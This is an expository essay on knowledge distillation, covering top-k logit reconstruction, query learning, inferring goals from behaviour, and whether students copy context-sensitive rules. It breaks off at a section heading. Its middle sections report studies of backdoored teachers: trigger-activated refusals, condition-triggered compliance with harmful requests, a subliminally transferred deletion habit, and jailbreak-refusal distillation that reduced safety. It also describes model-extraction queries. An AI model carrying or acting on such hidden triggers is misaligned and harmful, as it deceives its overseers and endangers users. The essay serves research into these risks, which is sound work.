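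Developers who own the teacher often store only the $k$ largest probabilities for the next token, rescaled to add up to one. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, measured how large $k$ must be for the stored probabilities to determine all the others.

A list can determine them because a language model's probabilities are not free to vary independently. At each position in a text the teacher computes a hidden state $g$, which consists of $d$ numbers, and obtains the logits for the whole vocabulary as $z = Ug + b$, where the matrix $U$ and the offsets $b$ are fixed. Anyone who knows $U$ and $b$ therefore needs only $g$. Rescaling the list preserves the ratios between its entries. For two tokens $v$ and $w$ on the list, with probabilities $q_v$ and $q_w$,

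$$\log\frac{q_v}{q_w} = (u_v - u_w)\cdot g + (b_v - b_w),$$

where $u_v$ is the row of $U$ for token $v$. This is one linear equation in $d$ unknowns. A list of $k$ tokens gives $k-1$ independent equations at most, so it fixes $g$, and with it the full distribution, only if $k \ge d+1$. The model Qwen3-8B has a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, so 4,097 probabilities determine all of its roughly 152,000.

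Khanbayov and Kurban checked this on seven open models with hidden states of 2,048 to 8,192 numbers, reconstructing the full distribution at 64 positions. At $k = d+1$, the median KL divergence between the true distribution and the reconstruction was below one in a million for all seven. Two Llama models already met that standard at $k = d$, and the researchers could not measure shorter lists for the two Gemma models. The lists they found in published distillation work had 10 to 128 entries, making them 14 to about 500 times too short. The 256 entries Google DeepMind used for Gemma 3 would be too few for any of the seven teachers.

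A short rescaled list does not show how much probability the teacher gives to tokens outside it. In an example with twelve tokens and a list of four, the teacher gives the unlisted tokens 0.2 in total and a student gives them 0.6, but the ratios within the list are the same. The loss on the list is therefore zero, even though the KL divergence over all twelve tokens is 0.335. Khanbayov and Kurban found a similar error in a small Llama model trained only on lists of 256 tokens. It gave the unlisted tokens 0.078 on average, compared with 0.022 for its teacher and 0.047 for a student trained on full distributions. Adding the ordinary next-token loss reduced the 0.078 to 0.054.

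The paper credits the threshold to earlier work, and using it requires $U$, which an outsider buying access to a model doesn't normally get. The threshold also applies to a single position. A student trains on many positions and can combine what it learns from them, so it can still learn the teacher's behaviour from short lists. In one comparison, lengthening the list from 64 to 1,024 reduced the student's KL divergence by a factor of only 1.13, while the choice of teacher and student changed it by a factor of 1.92. Even the complete distribution describes how the teacher behaves after only one particular text.

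### Records and questions

A student who can send the clerk invented requests may need far fewer answers than one who learns from records of whatever requests came in. Suppose the clerk refuses everything above a fixed limit, a whole number of pounds from 1 to 1,024. A student who always asks about the middle of the remaining range halves the candidates each time and finds the limit in ten questions. By the sample bound, 199 random records are enough to be 95% sure of 95% agreement with the clerk. Finding the exact limit from random records requires one record at the limit and another one pound above it, which takes about 1,500 records on average if all amounts are equally common.

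In the 1980s, Dana Angluin developed much of the theory of learning by asking questions. In her best-known setting, the student can ask what the teacher does on any input (a membership query). It can also propose a complete rule and ask for an input on which that rule fails (an equivalence query). With both, a student can exactly learn any yes-or-no rule that a machine with finitely many internal states could carry out, and the number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of states. Membership queries alone may not be enough. If a clerk refuses just one of a million kinds of request, nearly every question gets the answer "approve" and rules out only one kind.

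Nobody can reliably answer an equivalence query about a language model. The practical substitute is to test the proposed rule on many random inputs, but passing shows only that the rule agrees with the teacher on typical inputs.

Research on model extraction, in which an outsider copies a model by querying it, shows that well-chosen queries can reveal a lot about a model. High-fidelity extraction aims to reproduce the target's outputs, including its mistakes, whereas other extraction aims only for a model that does the task well. For small networks whose output is made of straight-line pieces, researchers have recovered the parameters almost exactly, apart from changes that don't affect any output, such as reordering the units. They searched for the inputs at which the slope of the output changes, since each of these reveals something about one unit. Researchers have recovered less from large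 language models. The algebra behind the top-k threshold also lets an outsider recover a model's hidden dimension and output layer from queries, according to work that Khanbayov and Kurban cite, but this leaves out the layers that compute the hidden state.

All these methods depend on knowing the general form of the rule, because the questioner uses it to choose which inputs to try. On-policy distillation also goes beyond fixed records, but it uses texts the student generates, which may not be the ones that best separate the candidate rules.

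### From the rule to the goal behind it

Even with the clerk's answers for all sixteen kinds of request, the student can't tell what the clerk is trying to achieve. The clerk may refuse large requests to protect the company from bad debts, or to avoid the extra paperwork. If the company took out insurance against bad debts, only a clerk worried about them would have a reason to start approving large requests.

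*Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) gives the example of one agent helping another, which could be altruism, an expectation of something in return, or the start of an alliance. The same norm can also produce behaviour that looks conflicting to an observer. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, describe two people who follow the same norm when they see someone in pain. One calls a nurse and the other goes over to hold the person's hand.

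Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to infer goals from behaviour. It represents a goal as a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and usually assumes that the agent nearly maximises its reward. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites a proof that an observer can in principle identify an agent's goal by choosing which environments to watch it in. The proof assumes that the agent is optimal and generalises perfectly to new environments, and that the observer can see everything relevant. According to the paper, these assumptions are unlikely to hold for language-model agents.

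Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what the observer can infer without assuming that the agent is rational. They describe an agent by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which is the agent's way of turning a goal into behaviour, biases included. Together they produce the policy $\pi = p(R)$, which gives the agent's action in every situation. To make the problem as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows all of $\pi$, but the observer sees nothing else.

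Without further assumptions, $\pi$ places no restriction on the goal. For any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and produces $\pi$ anyway. Some very different accounts of the clerk therefore fit the same sixteen answers:

| Goal | How the clerk chooses |
|---|---|
| Avoid bad debts | Usually picks the answer that serves the goal |
| Run up bad debts | Usually picks the answer that defeats the goal |
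| None | Follows the sheet |
| Give the answers on the sheet | Always picks the answer that serves the goal |

Preferring the simplest account, as scientists do when several theories fit their data, does not rule out the last two accounts in the table, because they are about as simple as any account can be. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair of planner and reward that yields $\pi$ must contain enough information to produce $\pi$, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The last two accounts are little more complex than the behaviour, because a short piece of code turns a program for $\pi$ into "no goal, follow $\pi$" or "the goal is to do whatever $\pi$ does".

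Simplicity also doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite. The reversed planner $-p$ treats every goal as $p$ would treat its negative, so $-p$ applied to $-R$ gives the same behaviour as $p$ applied to $R$, and the program needs only two changes of sign. The explanation that the clerk wants bad debts and reliably fails to get them is therefore about as simple as the explanation that the clerk wants to avoid them.

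The remaining premise is that the account people would find reasonable is much more complex than these degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture and argue for it informally. A reasonable account has to specify how biased a person is in each situation, for instance why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People's judgements of what counts as rational differ between cultures and can change with the order of the questions. Despite a very long search, nobody has found a simple procedure for working out goals from behaviour. If the conjecture is right, preferring simpler accounts leads an observer away from the reasonable one. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which they call normative assumptions, and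 that observation alone can't supply them.

The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. A reasonable account of a person is surely complicated, but the argument depends on whether it is more complicated than the person's behaviour, which is complicated too. If people really do pursue goals by biased methods, the shortest program that produces their behaviour might represent those goals and methods. The degenerate accounts would then have to include that program, so they would be slightly longer. A reasonable account does contain information that the behaviour doesn't determine, but so does any particular program that produces the behaviour.

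Few people think simplicity is useless in physics, though the same reasoning might seem to apply there, since one could write the whole history of the universe into the laws and leave the starting conditions empty. Physicists are looking for a theory that predicts what will happen, including in experiments nobody has done yet. The observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, by contrast, can already predict everything the agent will do and is asking which part of the agent's make-up to count as its goal.

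Even if the conjecture is false, the reversed account can't be ruled out. If the reasonable account were the shortest of all, the reversed one would be only a few symbols longer, and changing the programming language can alter lengths by more than that. Asking the clerk doesn't solve the problem either, because the reply is just more behaviour, and treating it as honest assumes something about how the clerk's goals lead to what the clerk says.

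Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, accept that some assumption is necessary and look for weak ones. They first assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This still allows the reversed account, so they also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows the person's goal in some of the tasks. They tested both versions in a simple navigation task, using simulated agents with known biases such as shortsightedness or overconfidence. Learning the agent's planner sometimes gave better estimates of its goal than assuming the wrong bias. But to learn the planner, they had to replace an exact planning algorithm with a neural network, and the network's inaccuracies outweighed the benefit of learning.

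Slightly wrong assumptions may do little harm in practice. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed model of a person can cause a large error in the inferred goal, but the proof relies on a contrived case. In the paper's experiments, the inferred goals improved steadily as the model of the person got better.

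*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) doesn't require settling on one account. It assumes that the agent acts on some internal model of the world, and uses the agent's behaviour in a familiar environment to work out bounds on what it might do in a new one. The result is a range of possibilities, similar to the 64 rules that fit the clerk's records.

A student that has all sixteen of the clerk's answers can still reproduce them without inferring the clerk's goals. The goals start to matter when the student has to answer a request that the records don't cover, because a guess about those goals is then one of the few things it can base an answer on.

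### Deep values and surface preferences

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen et al., 2025) tests whether language models extend a person's choices based on the values behind them or on surface features. Each trial shows a model a series of one user's choices between two AI tools, in which one value always goes with one surface feature. For example, the user might always choose a tool that avoids harm and adapts to its users over one that corrects past errors and behaves the same for everyone. The test question then swaps the surface features, so the tool that avoids harm behaves the same for everyone and the one that corrects past errors adapts to its users. The model has to predict which tool the user would choose. The score is the share of predictions that follow the value, so random guessing would score 0.5.

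The values were six moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross and five social values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Crowdworkers helped select twenty pairs of surface features that people regard as shallow and neutral. The researchers combined these into 400 patterns across eight areas, including healthcare, finance and law, and gave each model 12,000 test questions.

All nine models scored below 0.5, and the overall rate was 0.30. The models were two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash, two of GPT-4o, three of GPT-4.1 and two of Llama 3, so the newest dated from April 2025. In a comparison of prompts, rates with the standard prompt ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 mini to 0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones overall. The user's values mattered more than the model's size, with a rate of 0.51 when the user favoured tradition and 0.42 when the user favoured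 universalism.

The number of examples made almost no difference to the rate, which was 0.31 with the shortest series and 0.30 with 20 or 40 examples. This is to be expected, since both explanations fit every example, however long the series. The benchmark therefore measures which of the two explanations the models tend to choose. Telling the models to go by the user's underlying values raised the rate only to 0.33, and having them reason step by step lowered it to 0.25.

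The examples don't make either answer correct, so 0.30 doesn't mean that the models got 70% of the answers wrong. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that following the value isn't always the reasonable prediction, and that a perfect link between value and feature is a worst case. In one of their validation studies, people predicted the value-based choice 91% of the time, but the researchers had told them which value the user held, so the study doesn't show how well people would work out the value from the choices. The models also learned from examples in a prompt, with no change to their parameters, so a student trained on thousands of such choices might behave differently. Real choices would also usually be more informative. If the user's choices followed a fixed rule, a single example that separated the value from the surface feature would rule out one of the two explanations.

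## Whether fixed behaviour is copied better than context-sensitive behaviour

An example that separates two rules can only help a student if it is in the training data. This is the main reason to expect that a student will copy fixed behaviour more faithfully than behaviour that changes with context. The argument has three premises:

- A fixed rule is visible in every relevant output.
- A conditional rule reveals its exception only when the condition occurs.
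- The student trains on a limited number of outputs.

If all three are true, the student sees fewer examples of the exception than of the general habit, and it may see none.

### How often a sample misses the exception

Suppose a share $p$ of requests meets the condition. The chance that $n$ independent requests include none of them is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

With 3,000 training examples, a typical number in the experiments below, the results are:

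| How often the exception arises | Average number in 3,000 examples | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 150 | Practically zero |
| 1 in 100 | 30 | Practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3 | 74% |

Even when a sample includes an exception to the teacher's usual behaviour, it may contain too few examples for the student to learn from. If the exception occurs in one of every 1,000 outputs, a sample of 3,000 has a 42% chance of containing two or fewer examples. If it occurs in one of every 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 outputs for a 95% chance of getting at least one.

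The calculation doesn't depend on whether the rule is conditional, because $p$ is the share of requests that trigger a particular behaviour. Suppose only one request in 10,000 is large, and a plain-rule clerk refuses every large request whatever the context. About three in four samples of 3,000 records would contain no refusals. Suppose instead that half of all requests are urgent, and another clerk approves urgent requests and refuses the rest. That rule depends entirely on context, but 3,000 records would contain about 1,500 examples of each answer, so the student would find the second clerk much easier to copy. The argument therefore concerns rare behaviour, and applies to context-sensitive rules only when the condition is rare.

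Allowing for conditional rules also gives the student more possibilities to consider. By the sample bound from the previous section, a student that assumes only size matters has four candidate rules and needs 88 records to be 95% sure of 95% agreement. If it allows for the urgent mark as well, it has 16 candidates and needs 116 records. It needs the extra 28 records whichever rule the clerk follows, because even if the mark makes no difference, the student has to find that out.

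### Benchmark knowledge and triggered refusal

Mansurov and colleagues ran the closest published test of the claim. They compared knowledge of benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) with a backdoor that made the teacher respond to any prompt containing a trigger with the same refusal sentence.

The teachers were Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-4B, small open models from Alibaba and Google. Each taught a student of its own size and a smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B or Gemma-2B. For the benchmark experiments, the researchers trained the teachers on either GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, or ARC-Challenge, which has school-level ones. The GPQA teachers trained on the same questions that the researchers later used to test the students, while the ARC teachers trained on separate questions.

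The teachers then answered 3,000 questions from Dolly, a public collection of instructions, and wrote 3,000 continuations of number sequences. Students learned either from this text alone (sequence distillation) or from the teacher's 1,000 highest-scoring tokens at each position (logit distillation). The two kinds of data and two methods gave four training channels, none of which contained benchmark questions or examples of triggered refusal.

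Averaged over the four students, and for refusal over four different triggers as well, the results were:

| Measure | Before training | Text, numbers | Logits, numbers | Text, Dolly | Logits, Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA accuracy | 26.25% | 29.42% | 28.15% | 31.06% | 31.06% |
| ARC-Challenge accuracy | 72.74% | 75.09% | 74.66% | 75.90% | 75.24% |
| Refusal of triggered prompts | 2.19% | 2.12% | 9.91% | 1.31% | 31.03% |

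Students trained on text refused 1.72% of triggered prompts on average, slightly less than the untrained students' 2.19%. Logit distillation raised the average to 20.47%. The highest figure was 85.5%, for Gemma-4B trained on Dolly with the most effective trigger.

These students learned when to refuse much better than they learned what to say. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged which responses were refusals. None of the students ever produced the teacher's exact sentence, so even the student that refused 85.5% of the time scored zero on exact wording. Students refused in their own words, and some described the trigger as a mistake in the prompt, which the teacher's fixed sentence didn't do.

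### How much each student gained

The raw scores make the two properties hard to compare, because the teachers' advantage over their students was much larger for refusal than for the benchmarks. A fairer measure is the share of that advantage that the student acquired:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{student after training} - \text{student before training}}{\text{teacher} - \text{student before training}}.$$

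Under logit distillation on Dolly, Gemma-4B's GPQA accuracy rose from 29.29% to 35.86%, while its teacher scored 64.65%. It gained 6.57 points out of a possible 35.36, or 19%. Its triggered refusals rose from 1.5% to 85.5%, compared with the teacher's 100%, which is 85% of the advantage. The same calculation for all four students, using Dolly and the most effective trigger, gives:

| Student | GPQA, text | Refusal, text | GPQA, logits | Refusal, logits |
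|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9% | 3% | 17% | 70% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 17% | 0% | 12% | 19% |
| Gemma-4B | 19% | 0% | 19% | 85% |
| Gemma-2B | 12% | −2% | 9% | 56% |

Students acquired more of the benchmark knowledge when distilled on text, but every student acquired more of the conditional behaviour when distilled on logits. The size of this reversal depends on the trigger. With the other three triggers, Gemma-4B still acquired about 40% of the refusal behaviour, but Qwen3-0.6B acquired only 6% to 11%, slightly less than its share on GPQA. Still, if conditional behaviour were inherently harder to copy, we would not expect students to acquire so much more of it under any form of distillation.

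The sampling argument predicts the failure with text, because the students' data contained no triggered prompts and $p$ was therefore zero. Logits can carry information about answers that the teacher didn't give, which is how Hinton and colleagues' student learned to recognise threes without seeing one. A backdoored teacher may give refusal a little extra probability on prompts that resemble triggered ones, and logit distillation passes that extra probability on to the student.

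The benchmark gains are harder to explain, because the training data contained no benchmark questions either. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that training a teacher on a benchmark slightly changes its outputs on many prompts, even unrelated ones, whereas a backdoor changes them only when the trigger is present. If so, it would matter how widely the outputs change, which is different from whether the behaviour depends on context, since the answer to a chemistry question also appears only when someone asks the question.

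Other differences between the two properties, and in how the researchers tested them, could also have affected the results. Benchmark knowledge consists of many separate answers, while the backdoor is one response that every student could already give in some form. The researchers also trained separate teachers for each property, and measured accuracy for benchmark knowledge and refusals for the backdoor.

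Some of the benchmark gains are also weak evidence. GPQA has four options per question, so guessing gives 25%, and all the students started between 24% and 30%. The test had 198 questions, so Gemma-4B's gain of 6.57 points is 13 more correct answers. Mansurov and colleagues also trained Qwen3-0.6B on number sequences from a teacher that had not been trained on GPQA. Its GPQA score still rose by 2.02 points, more than half the gain it made with a GPQA-trained teacher.

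The ARC-Challenge results for the same student are more convincing. It started at 50.00% and reached 57.25% when trained on Dolly text from an ARC-trained teacher, but fell to 49.23% when the teacher had not been trained on ARC. The Gemma students barely improved on ARC. Mansurov and colleagues attribute this to Gemma-4B already being near the ceiling. Its teacher scored slightly lower than the untrained student, so it had no advantage to pass on. But Gemma-2B started almost 11 points behind the same teacher and gained at most 0.34 points.

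Most of these figures come from a single training run, and distillation results can vary greatly with the random seed. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), students trained in the same way with three different seeds acquired a teacher's habit of deleting things at rates from 8.8% to 59.8%. Differences of a few points on GPQA could therefore be due to chance, but the difference between 1.5% and 85.5% is much less likely to be.

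### When the condition appears in the training data

If rarity is the problem, students should copy conditional behaviour better when their data contain more examples of the condition. Two other backdoor studies support this.

De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, used six teachers that were more likely to answer harmful requests when a prompt met some condition. They distilled each teacher into a Llama 2 model by matching logits on Alpaca, a public set of instructions. When the condition was present, the teachers complied with between 10.3% and 93.3% of 300 harmful requests, but no student complied with more than 5.7%. For three of the six students, the condition made compliance no more likely.

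The conditions occurred in at most about 1% of the training prompts. The exception itself probably came up even less often, because it also required a harmful request and Alpaca consists mostly of ordinary instructions. De Muri and colleagues then built their own backdoor and varied how many training prompts had something in common with its condition. Students adopted the behaviour more strongly when there were more of these prompts. The full condition remained rare, so partial exposure was enough for students to pick up the behaviour when they could see the teacher's probabilities.

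These students copied less than Mansurov and colleagues' logit-trained students did, even with that study's less effective triggers. One possible reason is that safety-trained models already refuse readily, so a small push may be enough to make them refuse more. Getting them to answer harmful requests means working against their safety training.

Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, tested whether students copy a context-sensitive behaviour when its condition appears often in training. Their teachers, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, refused prompts that contained a trigger. The students trained on 3,000 prompts with the teacher's responses and probabilities. When none of the prompts contained the trigger, the students refused at most 2.4% of triggered prompts in later tests. When 150 of the prompts (one in 20) contained the trigger, always in the same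 position, the students refused 95% to 97% of triggered prompts, compared with nearly 100% for the teachers.

For the Qwen student, the smallest of the three, the researchers also varied the number of triggered prompts. It refused 7% of the time with 60 triggered prompts and 98% of the time with 300. The arithmetic above would not have predicted this threshold, because 60 examples show the exception many times and the student still failed to learn it. The researchers kept the total fixed at 3,000 examples, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of triggered examples from the effect of their share of the data.

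Sampled text was enough to pass on much of this behaviour. The Qwen student refused 62% of triggered prompts after training on the teacher's text alone, and 95% when it also had the teacher's probabilities. In Mansurov and colleagues' experiments, text passed on almost nothing. The two studies used different models and triggers, but the most important difference is surely that Sumit and colleagues trained their students on text that included the condition.

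In a comparison without a teacher, students trained on the same prompts, with responses written by people for ordinary prompts and the fixed refusal for triggered ones. The Llama and Gemma students learned the exception from 150 clear examples nearly as well as they had with a teacher, refusing 87% to 93% of triggered prompts. The Qwen student refused only about 10%.

### Conditions that are hard to recognise

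The trigger's placement matters as well as its frequency. When its position varied from prompt to prompt, Sumit and colleagues' student models refused only 16%, 47% and 79% of triggered prompts in the three families, even though the number of examples and the refusal were the same. The researchers suggest that a condition that always appears in the same surroundings gives the student a more consistent signal. A clerk's student would have a similar problem if customers stopped using the urgent mark and instead mentioned their deadlines somewhere in the letter.

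Real conditions are often much harder to recognise than a fixed string of characters. For example, whether a model should answer a question about a historical massacre may depend on what the person wants to know. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had this kind of difficulty in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, when they tried to make models safer by having them copy a teacher's refusals.

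Their teacher was OpenAI's o1-mini, which responded to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts, meaning attempts to get a harmful answer out of a model, in ten languages. Three open models trained on these responses. Zhang and colleagues then tested them on 3,150 other prompts and measured how often they gave an unsafe answer. The teacher did so 3.1% of the time. All three students' rates went up in the main run:

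| Student | Before training | Trained on all replies | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Llama's rise was not statistically significant over several runs. The other two were, with averages of 19.7% for Gemma and 8.6% for Qwen.

The last column comes from a follow-up experiment. A separate language model classed 57.2% of o1-mini's replies as simple refusals and 33.1% as borderline, meaning harmless but close to harmful material. Some borderline replies discussed controversial history, for instance, or compared safe and unsafe ways to respond. Training on the simple refusals alone made Llama and Qwen safer than they were originally, and cut Gemma's deterioration by more than half.

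More than 9,000 of the replies were borderline, so rarity can't explain this result. The students may have learned the teacher's willingness to engage with sensitive requests without learning the distinctions that kept its answers safe. If so, this is a real case in which students copied a common, context-sensitive behaviour badly and a more uniform one better.

However, this isn't a clean test of the claim, because dropping the borderline replies also left a smaller training set, and a student trained on less data may lose less of its earlier safety training. The students' mathematics scores fell by similar amounts with either set, which is evidence against that explanation. Zhang and colleagues also think that the students amplified the teacher's own weaknesses and lost some of their earlier training. Gemma became less safe even when trained only on simple refusals, so uniform behaviour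 did not guarantee a good copy. Finally, the rate of unsafe answers measures how well the students did the task, which can change even if they match the teacher's replies just as closely.

A robotics experiment seems to offer more direct support. Tu (2026), in *Externalise the Memory*, trained students on the behaviour of a language model that controlled a robot arm. Before each attempt to reach a cube, the teacher looked up notes and pictures from similar past attempts. An analysis of the arm's movements suggested that the students had learned the teacher's average correction to the arm's aim, but not how the correction varied with the situation. The situation varied in every attempt, so rarity does not obviously explain this result either.

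But the students did not have the teacher's notes. When Tu gave one student the notes, its success rate rose by 34 percentage points, to about the teacher's level of 49%. The same underlying model succeeded 48% of the time with the notes and no distillation. The teacher's adjustments evidently depended on the notes, so a student without them could not have reproduced the adjustments reliably. Tu calls this part of the analysis exploratory, and it covers a single task.

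Sumit and colleagues' students stored a conditional behaviour in their parameters and applied it only when the prompt required it. Tu's broader conclusion, that a model's parameters can only replace a conditional correction with a constant one, is therefore too strong. A constant correction is the best a student can do when nothing in its input indicates which correction is needed.

### One rule with many different acts

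The claim also assumes that people can say which rules are context-sensitive. *There is no sharp boundary between deontology and consequentialism*, a short online post, questions a related assumption in an argument about what neural networks learn. Deontology judges acts by rules such as "never lie", and consequentialism judges them by their results. The argument is that networks will learn something like deontological rules, because such rules are simpler than reasoning about consequences and networks tend to prefer simple solutions.

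One of its objections is that "choose the act with the best expected result" is itself a rule. In standard notation, the rule is to choose

$$a^*(x) = \arg\max_a \sum_o P(o \mid a, x)\,U(o),$$

where $P(o \mid a, x)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent takes act $a$ in situation $x$, and $U(o)$ is how good that outcome is. The formula never changes, but the act it recommends can change with every detail of the situation.

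The clerk's exception rule could come from a fixed principle of this kind. Suppose that 95% of customers with urgent requests pay their bills, compared with 85% of other customers. A large order earns £100 if the customer pays and loses £900 if not. A small order earns £10 or loses £30 in the same cases. Refusing an order earns nothing.

| Request | Expected profit from approving | Answer |
|---|---|---|
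| Small, not urgent | £4 | Approve |
| Small, urgent | £8 | Approve |
| Large, not urgent | −£50 | Refuse |
| Large, urgent | £50 | Approve |

A clerk who always maximises expected profit gives exactly the same answers as one who follows the exception rule. Observers might therefore describe the same behaviour as either a single fixed policy or a general habit with an exception.

The definition of context used so far avoids part of this problem because it concerns the answers, not the principle behind them. The answer to a large request changes when it is marked urgent, so the rule is context-sensitive however the clerk thinks of it. But we still have to decide which features belong to the request and which to the context. If the office printed a separate form for urgent orders, urgency would be part of the request. Each form would then always get the same answer, so the same rule would count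 as context-insensitive.

Relabelling the behaviour as fixed or context-sensitive does not change the student's data. The student still trains on the same four columns and the same answers and learns the same rule, so the label alone cannot affect fidelity. A useful claim about copying has to refer to something that affects the student, such as how often an answer appears, how easily the student can recognise when it applies, or how simply the student can represent the rule.

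How a rule is described can still matter if the description corresponds to something the student can compute. A student that can already estimate who will pay needs to learn only that the clerk approves profitable orders, and could then predict the clerk's answers to kinds of order that aren't in the records. A student without those estimates has to learn each answer separately. The post similarly argues that simplicity depends on the system doing the reasoning. For an agent that can carry out hundred-step plans, a five-step plan is as easy as a simple rule of thumb.

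This weakens the argument that simple rules have an advantage, but it doesn't show that networks learn all rules equally easily. A student may still be biased towards answers that change little from one input to the next. Experiments would have to establish whether the student itself has this bias.

### What an unvarying teacher leaves open

Fixed behaviour poses its own difficulty because the records don't show how far it extends. Suppose a clerk has approved 3,000 requests in a row. The clerk may approve everything, or may refuse some kind of request that hasn't come up yet. An exception that arises once in 1,000 requests has a 5% chance of not appearing in 3,000, so we can't confidently rule out rarer exceptions from the records.

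One clerk approves everything, while another refuses a single kind of request that arises once in 10,000. In 74% of samples of 3,000 requests, the second clerk's records contain no refusals, so they fit both clerks equally well. A student that learned "approve everything" from such records would copy the first clerk perfectly but miss the second clerk's exception. It would succeed with the first clerk because it assumes that a rule has no exceptions if it has seen none. A more cautious student, which expected the clerk to treat unusual requests differently, would copy the second clerk better.

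To solve this problem, the student needs varied requests, whether or not the clerk's answers vary. The student from the previous section considers only rules based on at most two features. If its records cover all eight kinds of non-urgent request and no urgent ones, four rules still fit, whether the clerk follows the plain rule or the exception rule. In either case, adding one large urgent request would leave two rules, and then adding one small urgent request would leave only the right one.

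Sumit and colleagues showed how far a behaviour can spread when the training data don't make its limits clear. They trained their teachers on ordinary prompts and on prompts with one particular trigger, but not on prompts with other meaningless strings. When the trigger had always come in the same position, the Qwen teachers refused 99% of prompts with another short string in that position, and their students refused 44%. The Llama teachers refused 71% and their students only 6%.

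These students closely matched their teachers' rate of refusal on triggered prompts, but differed greatly from them on other strings, in either direction. When the trigger's position varied, the Gemma students refused 26% of prompts with other strings, compared with 14% for their teachers. Gemma teachers trained with the trigger in one position also responded to it elsewhere in the prompt between 44% and 89% of the time. Their students, which had seen it only in that one position, did so 10% to 14% of the time.

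A developer who wants a student to copy a teacher's refusals faces the same problem. Zhang and colleagues collected replies only to jailbreak prompts. Even if a teacher refuses these prompts consistently, a student can't learn from the refusals alone where refusing should stop. The training data also need similar-looking requests that the teacher answers.

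## Rules that depend on information the student cannot see

More varied requests help a student only if it can see how they differ. Suppose the clerk follows the exception rule, but the office's scanner cuts off the corner of the form where customers mark a request as urgent, so the student gets three columns instead of four. The urgent mark is then hidden context, which is information that the teacher uses but the student's input lacks.

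### The average rule and the best possible agreement

Write $x$ for what the student sees, $c$ for the hidden context and $\pi(a \mid x, c)$ for the teacher's rule. The records show how often each answer goes with each $x$:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\,\pi(a \mid x, c).$$

This is the teacher's rule averaged over the hidden context, with each context weighted by how common it is for that $x$. It is all that a student can learn from separate records, however many it has. Tu's robot students, which learned their teacher's average correction but had no access to its notes, were in this position. A student agrees with the teacher most often if it always gives the likeliest answer, so its best possible agreement is

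$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_a P(a \mid x)\Big].$$

If 30% of large requests are urgent, the clerk refuses the other 70%. A student that cannot see urgency does best by refusing all large requests, which agrees with the clerk on 70% of them. If large requests make up a fifth of the post, the highest possible agreement over the whole post is 94%.

A student trained with the usual loss learns the probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. If it samples its answers from these probabilities, as language models often do when they generate text, it approves about as many large requests as the teacher, but often different ones. Its agreement with the teacher on large requests falls to 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, and it approves only 30% of the urgent ones.

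The average also depends on the mix of requests. If the urgent share of large requests rose from 30% to 60%, the clerk's rule would not change, but the student that refuses all large requests would agree with the clerk on only 40% of them.

A visible feature that is correlated with the hidden one can raise the highest agreement the student can reach. Suppose a third of large requests arrive at the end of the month and 70% of those are urgent, compared with 10% of the rest. The student can now approve large requests at the end of the month and refuse the others, which raises its agreement from 70% to 83%. But the clerk never looks at the date. If urgent requests later spread evenly over the month, still making up 30% of large requests, this student's agreement drops to 57%, below the 70% it would get by ignoring the date.

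### Telling hidden context from chance

A second clerk might refuse 70% of large requests by drawing lots. These records would have the same distribution as the first clerk's cropped ones, so a student couldn't tell the two clerks apart from any number of separate records. The first clerk's decisions look just as random to the student, even though they are perfectly consistent.

Other observations would distinguish the two clerks. The most useful is the missing mark, because the first clerk's answers follow it exactly. Soft outputs would also work, since the second clerk's records would give a refusal probability of 0.7 for every large request, while the first clerk's would give 1 for some and 0 for others. Another option is to return ten original forms, with their corners intact, to each clerk for a second decision. The first clerk would repeat all ten answers, while the second would do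 so with a probability of about 0.4%, assuming that the clerk draws lots afresh.

Soft outputs and repeated forms show that the student is missing information, but they don't help it predict the next answer, whereas grouped records might. If a customer's requests on a given day are either all urgent or all non-urgent, the first clerk treats them alike, so a student that has seen one answer can predict the rest.

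### How much of a teacher's rule is recoverable

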